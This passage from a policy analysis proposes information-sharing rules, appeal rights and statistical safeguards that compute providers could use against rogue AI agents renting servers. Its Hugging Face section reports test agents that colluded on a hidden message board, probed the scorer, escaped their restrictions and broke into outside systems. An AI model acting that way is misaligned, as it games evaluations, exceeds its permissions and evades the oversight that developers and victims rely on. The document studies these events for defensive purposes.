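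Provider A can therefore write, "This wallet paid for a server that attacked our customers," but not, "All members should refuse this wallet." Members shouldn't vote on whether to refuse a customer, and they shouldn't expel a company for continuing to serve one. Their contract can require each member to investigate and reply, since neither duty commits the member to refusing anyone. Shared software that rejects every match is riskier, because members would have jointly adopted a decision rule. Standard terms of service, such as Kelly and Saade's proposed ban on anonymous payments, also need legal review, because competitors would be agreeing on how they do business.

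Organisers can ask the Justice Department's Antitrust Division to review their plans before they start. In a 2014 letter, the Division told CyberPoint International, a security company, that it did not intend to challenge a proposed platform for sharing cyber threats. Such a letter doesn't prevent a private lawsuit, but it would show members where the government sees a problem.

### Model clauses for a compute safe harbor

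Congress could combine the breadth of 314(b) with the prompt dismissal in the 2015 act and settle the questions both laws leave open. The rules proposed below assume the membership test and combined trigger described earlier.

| Subject | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Who has protection | A registered compute provider that has checked the recipient's registration |
| Grounds for sharing | A reasonable basis to suspect that no accountable person controls an account, plus an act on a list in the statute. An agency may add acts by regulation after public comment. |
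| Information | Customer records and technical data. Contents only when the recipient needs them to recognise the agent, and with other people's data removed. The Stored Communications Act does not prevent this. |
| Claims barred | Claims under federal law, state law or contract for sending or receiving the message, or for not notifying its subject. A court must promptly dismiss them. |
| False accusations | No protection for a sender that knows a material statement is false or recklessly ignores signs that it is |
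| Action on a message | Protection for a short suspension if the recipient has checked its own records and made its own decision. Ordinary law governs permanent closure. |
| Permitted uses | Finding, investigating and restricting suspected agents, and protecting victims. No sales or pricing use. A sender keeps its protection if the recipient breaks this rule. |
| Competition | Exchanging the information does not violate antitrust law. Agreeing to refuse a customer, or exchanging prices or unrelated customer lists, has no protection. |
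| Government access | Agencies receive names only through existing legal procedures or with the customer's consent |
| Duration | No expiry date. If Congress repeals the law, messages already sent keep their protection. |

Of these rules, providers are most likely to resist the one on false accusations, because a customer's lawyer could allege recklessness in every case to avoid prompt dismissal. Congress could require the customer to support the allegation with specific facts before the case proceeds. Dropping the rule would be worse, because the people most likely to sue are those whom a provider has wrongly accused. Without the rule, a company could also knowingly lie about a competitor's customer and keep its protection.

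The rule on suspension goes further than 314(b), which doesn't clearly protect the recipient's decision. A recipient may have only minutes to stop a copy from spreading, so it needs some protection while it checks the message. It has less need for special protection when it closes the account permanently, because by then it has had time to examine its own records and contact the customer.

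## Refusing service on a shared suspicion without punishing the innocent

Suppose someone buys a refurbished laptop and uses it to apply for a business account at Bank D. The laptop's previous owner ran Larch Trading, and Bank A's alert to Bank D included the device number. Bank D's software finds the match and rejects the application. Compute providers could easily make the same mistake, because clouds reuse IP addresses and an honest customer may get one that an agent was using last week.

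A safe harbor doesn't prevent such errors and may encourage them, because a sender has less reason to be careful when nobody can sue it.

### What a bank's customer finds out

Bank D may use the alert to decide whether to open the account, but neither bank has to tell the applicant about it. The rule in the eCFR gives the applicant no way to see the alert, dispute it or have it corrected. Bank D can usually refuse an account without giving a reason. The applicant may ask it to reconsider, but someone who doesn't know about the device number won't think to produce the receipt for the laptop.

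Some banks seem to have told customers less than the law allows, for fear of revealing a suspicious activity report (SAR). When regulators asked in 2025 for ideas on reducing payment fraud, commenters asked what a bank could tell a customer during an investigation. FinCEN and four bank regulators answered on September 2 in the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026). A bank may tell a customer that suspected fraud is the reason for an account restriction or closure. It may also discuss the dates, amounts and parties of the transactions, and ask where the money came from. It still may not reveal that a SAR exists.

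The agencies allowed these explanations but did not require them. Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* notes that the statement changes no existing legal requirement, so National Law Review's *FinCEN Clarifies That Banks May Discuss Fraud and Account Closures* goes too far when it suggests that customers may now be entitled to more.

The statement also leaves open whether Bank D may mention Bank A's alert. It is about SARs, and the 314(b) rule separately requires banks to keep shared information confidential. A cautious bank would probably ask the applicant about the laptop without mentioning the alert. That would be enough here, because the applicant could then show the receipt.

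### The dispute over account closures

The joint statement is partly a response to a political argument about "debanking", which means closing or refusing accounts for reasons the customer considers unfair. President Trump's Executive Order 14331 of August 2025 took up complaints that banks had turned people away because of their politics, religion or lawful but unpopular business. That December, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency reported preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had restricted or given extra scrutiny to some lawful industries, including oil and gas, firearms and tobacco.

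New rules followed in 2026, barring three regulators from pressing banks to drop customers over their beliefs or protected speech, or solely because their lawful business is politically unpopular. FinCEN cites these rules in the joint statement, but they restrict the regulators, not the banks.

Other critics care more about banks' failure to explain account closures than about the politics. Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, wants regulators to make explanations compulsory.

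Banks argue that they rarely close accounts against a customer's wishes and that many of these closures result from legal requirements. Trew made this case for the American Bankers Association in *Closing the book on account closures* (2024), after a series of New York Times articles about customers whose banks had closed their accounts without much explanation. She argues that banks compete hard for customers and don't drop them lightly, but must follow strict rules against financial crime and can't always tell a customer everything.

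The 2026 statement weakens the part of that argument that rests on SAR secrecy. A practical objection remains, because a launderer who learns that a shared device gave him away can buy another one. A rogue agent could react the same way, and faster.

Neither side has shown how many closures are mistakes, and the British figures sometimes quoted don't show this either. In a June 2025 debate recorded in Hansard (2025), an opposition speaker cited nearly 400,000 closures in a year but conceded that many were legitimate or involved dormant accounts. The rules under debate give British customers 90 days' notice and a specific explanation in most cases, with an exception for suspected serious crime. Because of that exception, the rules would often not help a customer whom another bank had reported.

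US policy now puts conflicting pressures on banks. In June 2026 the U.S. Treasury strongly encouraged them to share more suspicions, and in September FinCEN and the bank regulators wanted customers to have more assurance of fair access. Banks can share decisions about accounts, so if one bank wrongly closes an account, another may take the closure for a considered judgment, and the customer still has no right to be told.

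### How often a flag would be wrong

Rogue agents, if they exist, are probably very rare among cloud customers, so even a good detector is unreliable. Suppose a million customers use both Provider A and Provider B, and 50 of them are rogue agents. Each provider's software detects 80% of the agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

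Provider A's software flags 40 of the 50 agents. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,950 customers, or about 1,000. If Provider A closed every flagged account, fewer than 4% of the closures would be correct.

Now suppose Provider A acts only when Provider B has independently flagged the same customer. The chance that both detect a given agent is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so they agree on 32 agents. The chance that both wrongly flag a given honest customer is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, so they should agree on about one honest customer. Under this rule, 18 agents escape, compared with 10 before.

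In practice, the two providers' errors would often have the same cause. A university laboratory that runs jobs all night through remote servers looks odd to both. If Provider B also flags a tenth of the honest customers whom Provider A flagged, both providers will have flagged about 100 honest customers.

| Evidence about the account | Rogue agents | Innocent customers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
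| One flag | 40 | About 1,000 | Under 4% |
| Two independent flags | 32 | About 1 | 97% |
| Two flags, with a tenth of the errors repeated | 32 | About 100 | 24% |
| One flag that the second provider copies | 40 | About 1,000 | Under 4% |

The last row matters most for a sharing scheme. If Provider B flags an account only because Provider A did, the account has two flags but no more evidence against it than before.

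Copying also makes the consequences of each error worse. Without sharing, each provider would wrongly close about 1,000 accounts, but only about one innocent customer would lose both. If each provider automatically copied the other's closures, about 2,000 innocent customers would lose both accounts. The providers would shut 48 agents out of both clouds instead of 32, so about 125 innocent customers would lose both accounts for each of the 16 additional agents. If ten providers all served the same million customers and copied one another's closures, roughly 10,000 innocent customers would lose all ten accounts.

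The results also depend on the assumed number of rogue agents. With 5 agents instead of 50, requiring two independent flags would catch about 3 agents and 1 innocent customer. With no agents, every flag would be wrong, and no one has yet confirmed a case of a rogue agent renting its own compute. Providers starting a new scheme should therefore expect nearly all early matches to be innocent customers.

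### Counting each observation once

Statisticians express the value of a flag as a likelihood ratio, meaning how much more often it appears on a guilty account than on an innocent one. Here the ratio for the first flag is 0.8 / 0.001 = 800. The odds that a customer is an agent start at about 1 to 20,000, and each new piece of evidence multiplies them:

odds after two flags = starting odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂

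Provider A's flag raises the odds in favour of an agent to about 1 to 25. An independent second flag multiplies those odds by 800, to about 32 to 1. If a tenth of Provider A's errors repeat, the second flag multiplies the odds by only 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, to about 1 to 3. A copied flag leaves the odds unchanged.

The scheme therefore needs a rule that a provider counts each observation once, no matter how many members repeat it. Provider B may review an account because of Provider A's message, but it may not treat that message as its own finding and close the account on that basis.

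The source field in the sample message already prevents double counting when a member passes on a warning. The same safeguard should cover suspensions and closures, because Provider B pausing an account at Provider A's request doesn't confirm Provider A's suspicion. Every report of a closure should state which facts the provider found in its own records, or that it found none.

Two providers can also make the same mistake without exchanging messages if they buy the same fraud-detection software or train the same model through federated learning. Members could measure how often this happens by checking a sample of one another's past false alarms. If Provider B had also flagged 100 of Provider A's 1,000 false alarms, its agreement with Provider A would multiply the odds of guilt by about 8, not 800.

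A message is still useful under this rule because it directs an analyst to a specific account. Provider B can have someone examine the one account that received the 60-gigabyte file, which it couldn't do for a million accounts. If the analyst finds no agent software and a researcher who can explain the transfer, the message was still useful even though the suspicion was wrong.

### Singapore's COSMIC platform

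Singapore's banks share customer information under rules that give customers more chance to respond than 314(b) does. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, launched COSMIC on April 1, 2024. MAS (2024) described it as the first central digital platform on which financial institutions share customer information to combat money laundering and related crimes. The six founding banks were DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citibank, HSBC and Standard Chartered, according to Rajah & Tann's *MAS Launches COSMIC Platform for FIs to Share Information on Customers*. They began with three risks in commercial banking: misuse of shell companies and other legal entities, misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

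A bank can use COSMIC to ask another bank about a customer, warn a particular bank, or put the customer on a watchlist that all members check. It may do any of these only if the customer shows several red flags. In 2021, MAS proposed that banks should share only when the customer couldn't legitimately explain the red flags, as Mondaq's *MAS consults on digital platform for financial institutions to share information* reported. The proposal set a higher threshold for the watchlist, where a bank would list a customer after reporting the customer to the authorities and deciding to end the relationship, according to Allen & Gledhill (2021).

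The more detailed safeguards appear in a draft of the rules that Rajah & Tann's *MAS Seeks Feedback on Requirements on FI-FI Information Sharing under COSMIC* (2023) summarises. MAS issued the final rules the following March. Under the draft:

- A bank that receives a warning must assess the customer's risk itself and keep a record of the assessment.
- Before it ends a relationship or refuses to start one, it must consider other information too, such as the results of its own investigation.
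- Before it puts a customer on the watchlist, it must raise its concerns with the customer unless that isn't practicable.
- It must promptly remove a listing that was a mistake or that new information no longer supports.
- It must correct errors and omissions, especially after the customer has explained something.

According to Rahmat Lim's *Bill passed to establish platform for financial institutions to share information*, a bank should not end a customer relationship because of COSMIC information alone. This is close to counting each observation once, since the receiving bank has to add something of its own before it acts. Section 314(b) has no such requirement.

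ASIFMA (2021), a trade association for Asia's financial markets, told MAS that its members were worried about giving customers a hearing before dropping them. One danger is that a bank's questions will reveal its suspicions to a launderer. To reduce the related danger of launderers learning the red flags, MAS planned to give the list to banks privately and make it illegal for them to pass it on. The exception for cases where a hearing isn't practicable should also help, though a bank could overuse it to avoid awkward conversations.

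According to Fintech News Singapore, COSMIC has led banks to file additional reports and close a "significant number" of suspicious accounts. MAS plans to expand it within two years to more banks and more kinds of crime, as Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026) also notes. The account closures alone don't show how well the safeguards work. Judging that would require knowing how many customers explained themselves successfully and how many listings the banks withdrew. MAS itself recognises the risk of "undue de-risking", in which banks drop customers to avoid any trouble.

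Compute providers should adopt the independent assessment and the duty to remove mistakes, but be more careful with the watchlist. Six large banks under one regulator can maintain a common list with some discipline, whereas a list open to hundreds of small hosts would invite the copying described above.

### Account-screening databases in the United States

US law already gives bank customers stronger rights when a bank refuses them because of a report from a database. Companies such as ChexSystems and Early Warning Services collect reports from banks about closed accounts, unpaid overdrafts and suspected fraud. Other banks check these reports when someone applies for an account. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 treats such companies as consumer reporting agencies, like credit bureaus.

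Suppose a bank refuses Mr Hale an account because of a ChexSystems report. The bank must tell him so and give him ChexSystems' contact details. He can get a free copy of his file if he asks within 60 days. If he disputes an entry, ChexSystems must ask the bank that supplied it to check, and must normally finish its investigation within 30 days. It must correct or delete anything that is wrong, incomplete or impossible to verify. If the entry stays, Mr Hale can add a short statement of his side. If it is deleted, he can ask ChexSystems to notify any company that received the report in the previous six months, or in the previous two years if the company obtained it for employment purposes.

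These rights apply only after the refusal, so Mr Hale may spend a month without an account because of someone else's mistake. The investigation may also involve little more than the original bank confirming its own entry. Even so, he learns which company holds the information and can make it respond, which he could not do after a 314(b) message.

The act does not normally apply to such a message. It excludes a report in which a company describes only its own dealings with a person, so Bank A can generally tell Bank B about Ms Reed's transactions without becoming a consumer reporting agency. The act also protects only individuals, so Larch Trading and most businesses that rent servers would have no rights under it.

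| | Section 314(b) | COSMIC | Screening databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the customer hear about the suspicion? | Only if the bank chooses to explain | Usually, before a listing | Yes, after a refusal based on the report |
| Can a bank refuse on shared information alone? | The rule doesn't forbid it | It should not | Yes |
| How does the customer get an error corrected? | No set procedure | By explaining it to the bank, which must correct its entry | By a dispute, normally with a 30-day limit |
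| Who hears about the correction? | No set procedure | Members see the corrected platform | Recent recipients, if the customer asks |

A compute scheme in which members sent names directly to each other would probably fall outside the act for the same reason as Bank A, as long as each member reported only what it had seen itself. The act might cover a central body that collected names and supplied them to members. The organisers should get legal advice, but they should offer the same basic rights whether or not the act applies, including to businesses. They would also need a faster procedure, since a month without servers could ruin a small company.

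### Four responses to a suspicion

Cloud companies can restrict an account without closing it. A compute scheme could ask its members to use four responses, in order of severity.

| Response | What the customer can still do | When a provider would use it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Everything | After one flag, or when a message matches an account | Software may send the request, but an employee assesses the reply |
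| Spending cap | Run existing machines, but not add more or send very large files to other hosts | While verification is under way, if the account may be growing or copying itself | Software may apply it, and an employee reviews it the same day |
| Pause with data preserved | Nothing, but files and logs stay intact | When the provider's own records add to the suspicion | An employee, with a second one reviewing it within 24 hours |
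| Closure | Retrieve their own data after proving who they are | When the evidence still holds after an investigation and a chance to reply | A senior employee who had no part in the pause |

**Verification** means asking the customer to confirm who is responsible for the account and what it is being used for. The provider should again use contact details that predate the suspicion. Someone who needs anonymity, such as a journalist, could have a lawyer or employer confirm that a real person is in charge without naming that person.

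A request may also warn an agent that the provider has noticed it, so the provider may need to impose a spending cap at the same time. A cap stops the account from renting another hundred GPUs but leaves an online shop running, so an honest customer might hardly notice it. A limit on transfers would inconvenience a customer who is legitimately moving a large model, but the provider could lift it after a short call.

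A **pause** stops the machines but keeps their disks. An online shop still goes offline, and a training run may lose any progress since its last save. Where possible, the provider should let a machine save its state first, or block only its outgoing connections so that visitors can still reach the website. The provider should keep the data in place throughout an appeal, both for the customer and as evidence. It should not release what may be a copy of an agent to someone whose identity it can't confirm.

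Closing an account should rarely be urgent, because a pause has already stopped the machines. In the university laboratory case, Provider B could cap the account, call the laboratory's director and let the current job continue. A researcher who explained the 60-gigabyte transfer within an hour would then lose no work, rather than a week of it.

### A wrong pause and a late one

A provider that always waits for certainty will let some agents keep running. The right response depends on how likely the suspicion is to be correct and on which mistake would be worse. Let *p* be the probability that an account belongs to a rogue agent, *D* the harm from leaving an agent running for an hour, and *H* the harm from stopping an innocent customer for an hour. A pause does more good than harm when

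*pD* > (1 − *p*)*H*

In the earlier example, there are 25 innocent customers for each agent among those flagged once. Pausing them is worthwhile only if an hour of the agent's activity does more than 25 times as much harm as an hour's outage does to a typical customer. If both providers flag a customer but a tenth of their errors repeat, that threshold falls to about 3 times. If the two flags are independent, a pause is worthwhile even when an hour's outage does 30 times as much harm as an hour of the agent's activity.

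The same flag can therefore justify different responses. An hour's outage may do serious harm if it hits a hospital's appointment system, but may go unnoticed on a forgotten test server. A spending cap has a much lower *H* than a pause, so a provider can impose it on weaker evidence. *D* is harder to estimate, because it depends partly on how quickly an agent makes further copies while the provider waits.

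A short verification period can reduce the harm to innocent customers. Suppose Provider A gives all 1,040 flagged customers two hours to verify themselves. If 90% of the innocent ones respond convincingly, about 100 remain unverified. If 10 of the 40 agents also get through with forged documents, 30 agents remain unverified. Pausing the unverified accounts would then stop about 3 innocent customers for each agent, instead of 25. But 30 agents would get two more hours, and 10 would stay online. The cap limits what they can do with that time, and a provider that already sees an account attacking other computers shouldn't give it the two hours.

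The 100 who don't respond would disproportionately include small businesses with nobody on duty at night, customers in distant time zones and people who don't read English well. Providers could let customers register an emergency contact and offer verification in the languages they sell in. They should also refund customers for the hours lost to a mistaken pause. A refund wouldn't cover a shop's lost sales, but the scheme could set up a fund for serious losses that members pay into when their messages break the rules.

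### Explaining the decision and hearing an appeal

A provider that pauses a customer's service should notify the customer at once. It should describe the activity that led to the pause, the time of the pause and what would resolve it, and disclose whether information from another provider contributed. It need not reveal exactly which signals its software uses. FinCEN suggests a similar approach for banks, advising that they can discuss the transactions in question, their own attempts to fix the problem and what the customer can do.

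A compute provider has no suspicious activity report (SAR) to keep secret, so it should normally give the customer the message's reference number. Mr Doyle could then ask about A-0147. A provider might delay details for a few days if disclosing them would help an agent's other copies escape, or if the police asked it to. It should record the reason and tell the customer when the delay ends.

The first appeal should go to an employee of the provider who was not involved in the decision. If service has been paused, ruling on the appeal within one working day seems reasonable, with a faster route for hospitals and other essential services. A small host may have only one suitable employee, so the member-owned body could lend it a reviewer from a shared group.

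A customer who disputes the message itself should be able to appeal to an independent panel that the body employs. The panel could order the sender to correct or withdraw the message. To avoid an illegal boycott, the panel should let each provider decide whether to serve the customer.

An agent could also appeal, using a persuasive letter and forged documents, and send the same appeal from 500 accounts to overwhelm the reviewers. The panel should therefore look for a person who can take responsibility, for example by combining a video call with an independent check of an employer or business address. It shouldn't give much weight to how well an appeal is written, because an agent can write better than many honest customers.

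### Getting a correction to everyone

Suppose Provider A discovers that it miscopied one digit in message A-0147 and that the 60-gigabyte file went to a different customer of Provider B. By then, Provider B has paused the laboratory's servers and, with permission, passed the message to a reseller and to Provider C. If Provider A sends the correction only to Provider B, the laboratory may still be unable to rent a server from the reseller or Provider C.

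The central body can solve this without storing anyone's name. It would record which members had received each message, in addition to the message's reference number, date and result. A member that passed a message on would have to report the new recipient. Provider A could then send its correction under the same number to every recipient. The correction would go out automatically, whereas a consumer with a ChexSystems file has to ask.

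Each recipient would have a day to do four things:

- remove the wrong detail from its blocklists and matching software
- review any restriction that relied on the message
- tell affected customers about the correction
- confirm to the central body that it has finished

The body would contact members that didn't confirm, and it could suspend access to named messages for those that repeatedly failed to confirm. Former members would still have to act on corrections, just as former FS-ISAC members must still protect the information they received.

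Deleting the message won't change the shared model's weights if a member has already used the laboratory's account as an example of a rogue agent in training. The member should correct the example before the next round of training, and nobody should rely on the model's score for that account until then.

If the panel can't decide whether a suspicion was justified, the message should carry a "disputed" label and a short statement from the customer until the message expires. A provider that receives an application from the laboratory would then see both accounts of what happened and have to check its own records before deciding whether to accept it.

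## How fast and how wide sharing must be to shrink a rogue agent population

Giving a flagged customer two hours to reply is reasonable only if an agent can't do much damage in two hours. One weekend in July 2026, AI agents broke into a server at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, and gained administrator-level access to several clusters of its machines in less than 13 hours. A compute scheme might have to work at that speed, at night, against an agent that can move to providers outside the scheme.

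### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the agents with ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well its models find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards. OpenAI had started all of the agents, and they ran inside its research environment rather than on accounts they had rented. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how fast a rogue agent could rent machines, but better evidence of how quickly many agents can act together and how slowly companies may notice.

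In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records over six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the safety research group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them took part in the attack. More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of the first message. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

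The dates below come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August, and partly from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What the agents did | What the companies knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left notes for one another and reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw some of this |
| June 27 | Probed OpenAI's internal network | Security software raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it need not stop. |
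| July 4–5 | Overloaded an internal software store | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the store, and took it offline. Cyber tests resumed on July 7. |
| July 8–10 | Set up a new message board and found working Hugging Face logins online | OpenAI's report mentions no alert |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion but did not know whose model was behind it |
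| July 16–17 | Continued to attack OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced the intrusion. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data. |
| July 19–20 | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, and the two companies then connected their cases |

The connection came from three matching details: stolen logins, the name of an OpenAI server, and an account at a third company where the agents had stored files. Hugging Face had found the server name and the account in its own investigation, though it is not clear when. If it had sent them to a list of AI developers and compute providers by July 16, OpenAI could have recognised its own server almost immediately instead of four days later. By then the attack on Hugging Face was over. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026),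 the agents were active inside OpenAI's network from July 13 to 19, so an earlier match might have limited the damage there.

A warning could have helped two other companies. One was Modal, a cloud computing company. The agents had taken over a Modal customer's application and used it as a base for the attack, though Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. At the other company, the agents used a customer's account for storage. Both customers were in much the same position as Mr Doyle, so a warning should have marked them as probable victims.

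On July 6, when it told the maker of the software store about a flaw that the agents had exploited, OpenAI could also have sent a general alert that agents from its tests were getting past their restrictions. But the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how much the agents had been communicating, so they might not have seen a reason to send one.

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting inside OpenAI and the discovery on July 20. Only the last four days were a delay between companies. A sharing scheme can shorten those four days, but it can't pass on a warning that a member has failed to recognise.

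Notifying everyone else took longer. By September 26, OpenAI had told more than 100 outside organisations that its models might have affected them, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Not all of those cases were part of the Hugging Face attack. Manifold Security, which sells AI security, counted 59 public incidents in which agents did harm their operators had not intended. The median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days, IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports. Companies may have privately warned those affected sooner, but other providers can't rely on public announcements.

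### What silence between competitors cost banks

Security researchers Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton measured a similar delay in 2008. Banks hire "take-down" companies to remove fake copies of their websites, but these companies didn't share their lists of these sites with one another, so one company might know about a fake site while the competitor hired to remove it did not. Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers* reports that this was true of more than a third of the fake pages, based on two large companies' lists.

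*Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that phishing sites stayed up about five days longer when the company responsible for removing them never heard about them. When the company heard late, the average delay was two days. Moore and Clayton estimated that the lack of sharing between two such companies alone put an extra $326 million a year at risk.

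Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* proposed that competing anti-phishing companies exchange unverified lists of suspected phishing sites, from which each company would pick out the sites that imitated its own clients. An executive at Cyveillance, one such company, objected that the best firms would stop investing in detection if they had to give the results to weaker competitors. Compute providers have less reason to worry about this because they don't sell their lists of suspects. But unverified lists suit them less well. Anyone can recognise a fake bank page by looking at it, while a customer suspected of being a rogue agent may turn out to be a university laboratory.

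### A simple model of growth and closure

The following model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its inputs.

Suppose an agent and its copies hold *n* accounts. Each account opens *b* new ones a day, and its provider has a chance *L* of finding it each day. The provider closes the account and shares what it knows. A share *c* of the accounts is at member providers, and *p* is the chance that a member can link one of its accounts to the one just found, perhaps through the same wallet or login key. Each find therefore closes, on average, a fraction *cp* of the other accounts as well. Daily growth per account is

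*b* − *L*(1 + *cp*(*n* − 1))

Let *b* be 0.2, so that five accounts together open one new account a day, and let *L* be 0.05, so that a provider takes 20 days on average to find an account. Without sharing, the population grows 15% a day. With sharing, growth slows as the population gets larger, because each find exposes more accounts. It stops when

*n* = 1 + (*b*/*L* − 1) / *cp*

If *p* is 0.4, the population levels off near 16 accounts when members hold half of them (*c* = 0.5), and near 26 when members hold 30% (*c* = 0.3). Starting from one account, the numbers develop like this:

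| Day | No sharing | *c* = 0.3 | *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 30 | 90 | 21 | 14 |
| 60 | About 8,100 | 26 | 16 |

Sharing makes little difference in the first two weeks, when there are few other accounts to expose. It works much better against a population that is already large. If a scheme with *c* = 0.5 started when an agent had 100 accounts, about 56 would remain after a day and 22 after a week.

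The decline would then stop near 16. When only one account is left, finding it exposes no others, and on average it opens new accounts faster than its provider can find it. Sharing therefore caps the population but does not end it unless *L* exceeds *b*, and then the population would die out even without sharing. A real population this small could also die out by luck, because the provider has a one-in-five chance of finding a lone account before it opens another.

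Better detection lowers the cap more than wider membership does. Doubling *L* to 0.1 reduces the cap from 16 to 6, while bringing every provider into the scheme reduces it only to 8 or 9. A scheme should therefore help small hosts detect agents and also send them other companies' findings.

### Survivors outside the scheme

In the model, every provider, member or not, shares what it finds. If only members share, the cap rises from 16 to 31 when members hold half the accounts, and from 26 to 84 when they hold 30%.

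It also keeps *c* fixed, which is more misleading. Members close linked accounts and non-members don't, so a growing share of the remaining accounts is at non-members and *c* falls. Suppose the agent opens half of its new accounts at members and half elsewhere. Sharing limits the number of accounts at members, but the number elsewhere eventually grows by about 5% a day, without limit. That is slower than 15%, but the population still doubles every two weeks.

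With these numbers, the total levels off only if members receive more than 75% of new accounts, or 1 − *L*/*b*. This threshold assumes that the agent doesn't learn. If it notices that its accounts last longer at certain small hosts, it can open all its new ones there. The organisers should therefore track where agents reappear and try to recruit those hosts. Recruiting another large cloud would add many customers but might not stop agents from using hosts outside the scheme. When a host refuses to join, the company that rents it machines may be able to enforce the rules through its reseller contract.

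### Agents that work together

Each account in the model opens new ones at the same rate, whatever the size of the population. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) drop that assumption in *Ecology of AI Agents*. Their model also compares additions with losses, but it counts active AI systems instead of accounts, and these can grow in number by stealing access, seizing machines or recruiting agents that are already running.

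If rogue agents work alone, their population grows only if each one is capable enough, however many there are. If they pool their work, larger groups succeed more often, even if no individual agent becomes more capable. A group must then exceed a critical size to grow, and shrinks if it is below that size. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

The Hugging Face records give the idea some support. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents together achieved things they probably could not have achieved separately, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Crawley and Tanaka stress that their theory is a toy and does not make precise predictions.

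They assume that a constant fraction of the population is lost in each period, and mention as an extension that larger populations might attract more detection. Sharing makes larger populations easier to detect, which could cap their size. If agents also need to collaborate to replace their losses, sharing could eliminate the population. For example, if groups of fewer than 20 agents can't replace their losses, a scheme that reduced the group below 20 would end it, even if larger groups grow quickly. Delay is also more dangerous in this case, because the population may pass the critical size before anyone reads a warning.

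### Hijacked accounts, private hardware and the cost of an account

An agent can also run on accounts it never opened. Criminals already do this on a large scale with stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid service. One thief who supplied a black-market reseller made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that another group tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts.

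Amazon described a case closer to self-supporting growth. For about a month from October 3, attackers' agents stole keys from exposed AI applications and used them to pay for the AI that powered further thefts (Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*). People had set the agents' targets and limits, so these were not rogue agents, but a rogue agent could grow the same way without having to pass a sign-up check. The useful response is to warn the owner of each key, who can cancel it. Amazon learned about the thefts from decoy servers, which a sharing scheme could also run to find agents that no provider has spotted.

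Agents on privately owned hardware are even harder to reach, and a provider may notice one only if it contacts a rented server. Sharing among providers could push agents towards private hardware.

The cost of opening accounts helps the scheme. In the model, the average account lasts 20 days without sharing, but five days with sharing once the population has levelled off. Suppose an agent spends $60 on a forged identity and a deposit, then earns $10 a day after paying its rent. It makes $140 on an account that lasts 20 days and loses $10 on one that lasts five. An agent that has to support itself would run out of money, *b* would fall, and the population might die out after all. An agent with stolen cards or a well-funded wallet could keep going for longer.

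### What delay costs

The analysis so far assumes that members act as soon as a provider finds an account. At *b* = 0.2, if nobody closes any accounts, the population grows to about 1.5 times its size in two days and 16 times in two weeks, which is the time limit for banks to reply to compulsory 314(a) requests.

Messages also become less useful as the agent changes its wallet, keys and software. Suppose half of the links between accounts stop working each day. The chance *p* would then depend on how long members take to act, and so would the level at which the population stops growing:

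| Time before members act | *p* | Accounts at the cap, if *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.39 | 16 |
| One day | 0.2 | 31 |
| Two days | 0.1 | 61 |
| One week | 0.003 | About 1,900 |

After two weeks the cap would be about 246,000 accounts, which is no limit in practice. But an hour's delay makes almost no difference, so an employee, if one is on duty, has time to look at an ordinary message.

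These results depend heavily on *b*, which could be much higher for a real agent. The message board at OpenAI went from one agent to about 1,200 in five days, which corresponds to a *b* of about 1.4. That is not a fair estimate for rented accounts, because the agents were already running and only had to find the board. But if accounts did multiply that fast, the population would grow 16-fold in two days instead of two weeks, and even an hour's delay in sharing would matter.

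### Messages for software and messages for people

Software should handle a message when a delay would make the message useless and the recipient can easily undo a mistake. This applies to a message that calls for a spending cap, but not to one that calls for closing an already paused account, since closure can wait and is hard to undo.

| Message | Time to act | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|
| A wallet, login key or file hash from an account that an employee has examined | Minutes | Software sends it and looks for matches. A match leads to a spending cap and a request for verification. |
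| A warning that an agent is copying itself to a particular provider | Minutes | Software applies a cap and calls the recipient's on-call employee, who decides whether to pause the account |
| A correction | Minutes for the wrong detail, a day for the rest | Software removes the detail, and an employee reviews any restrictions |
| A message naming a customer, with no sign of copying | The same day | An employee writes it and another reads it |
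| A question about a customer | One or two days | An employee |
| A description of how an agent finds money or machines | A week | Analysts, who check it before anyone changes the detection software |

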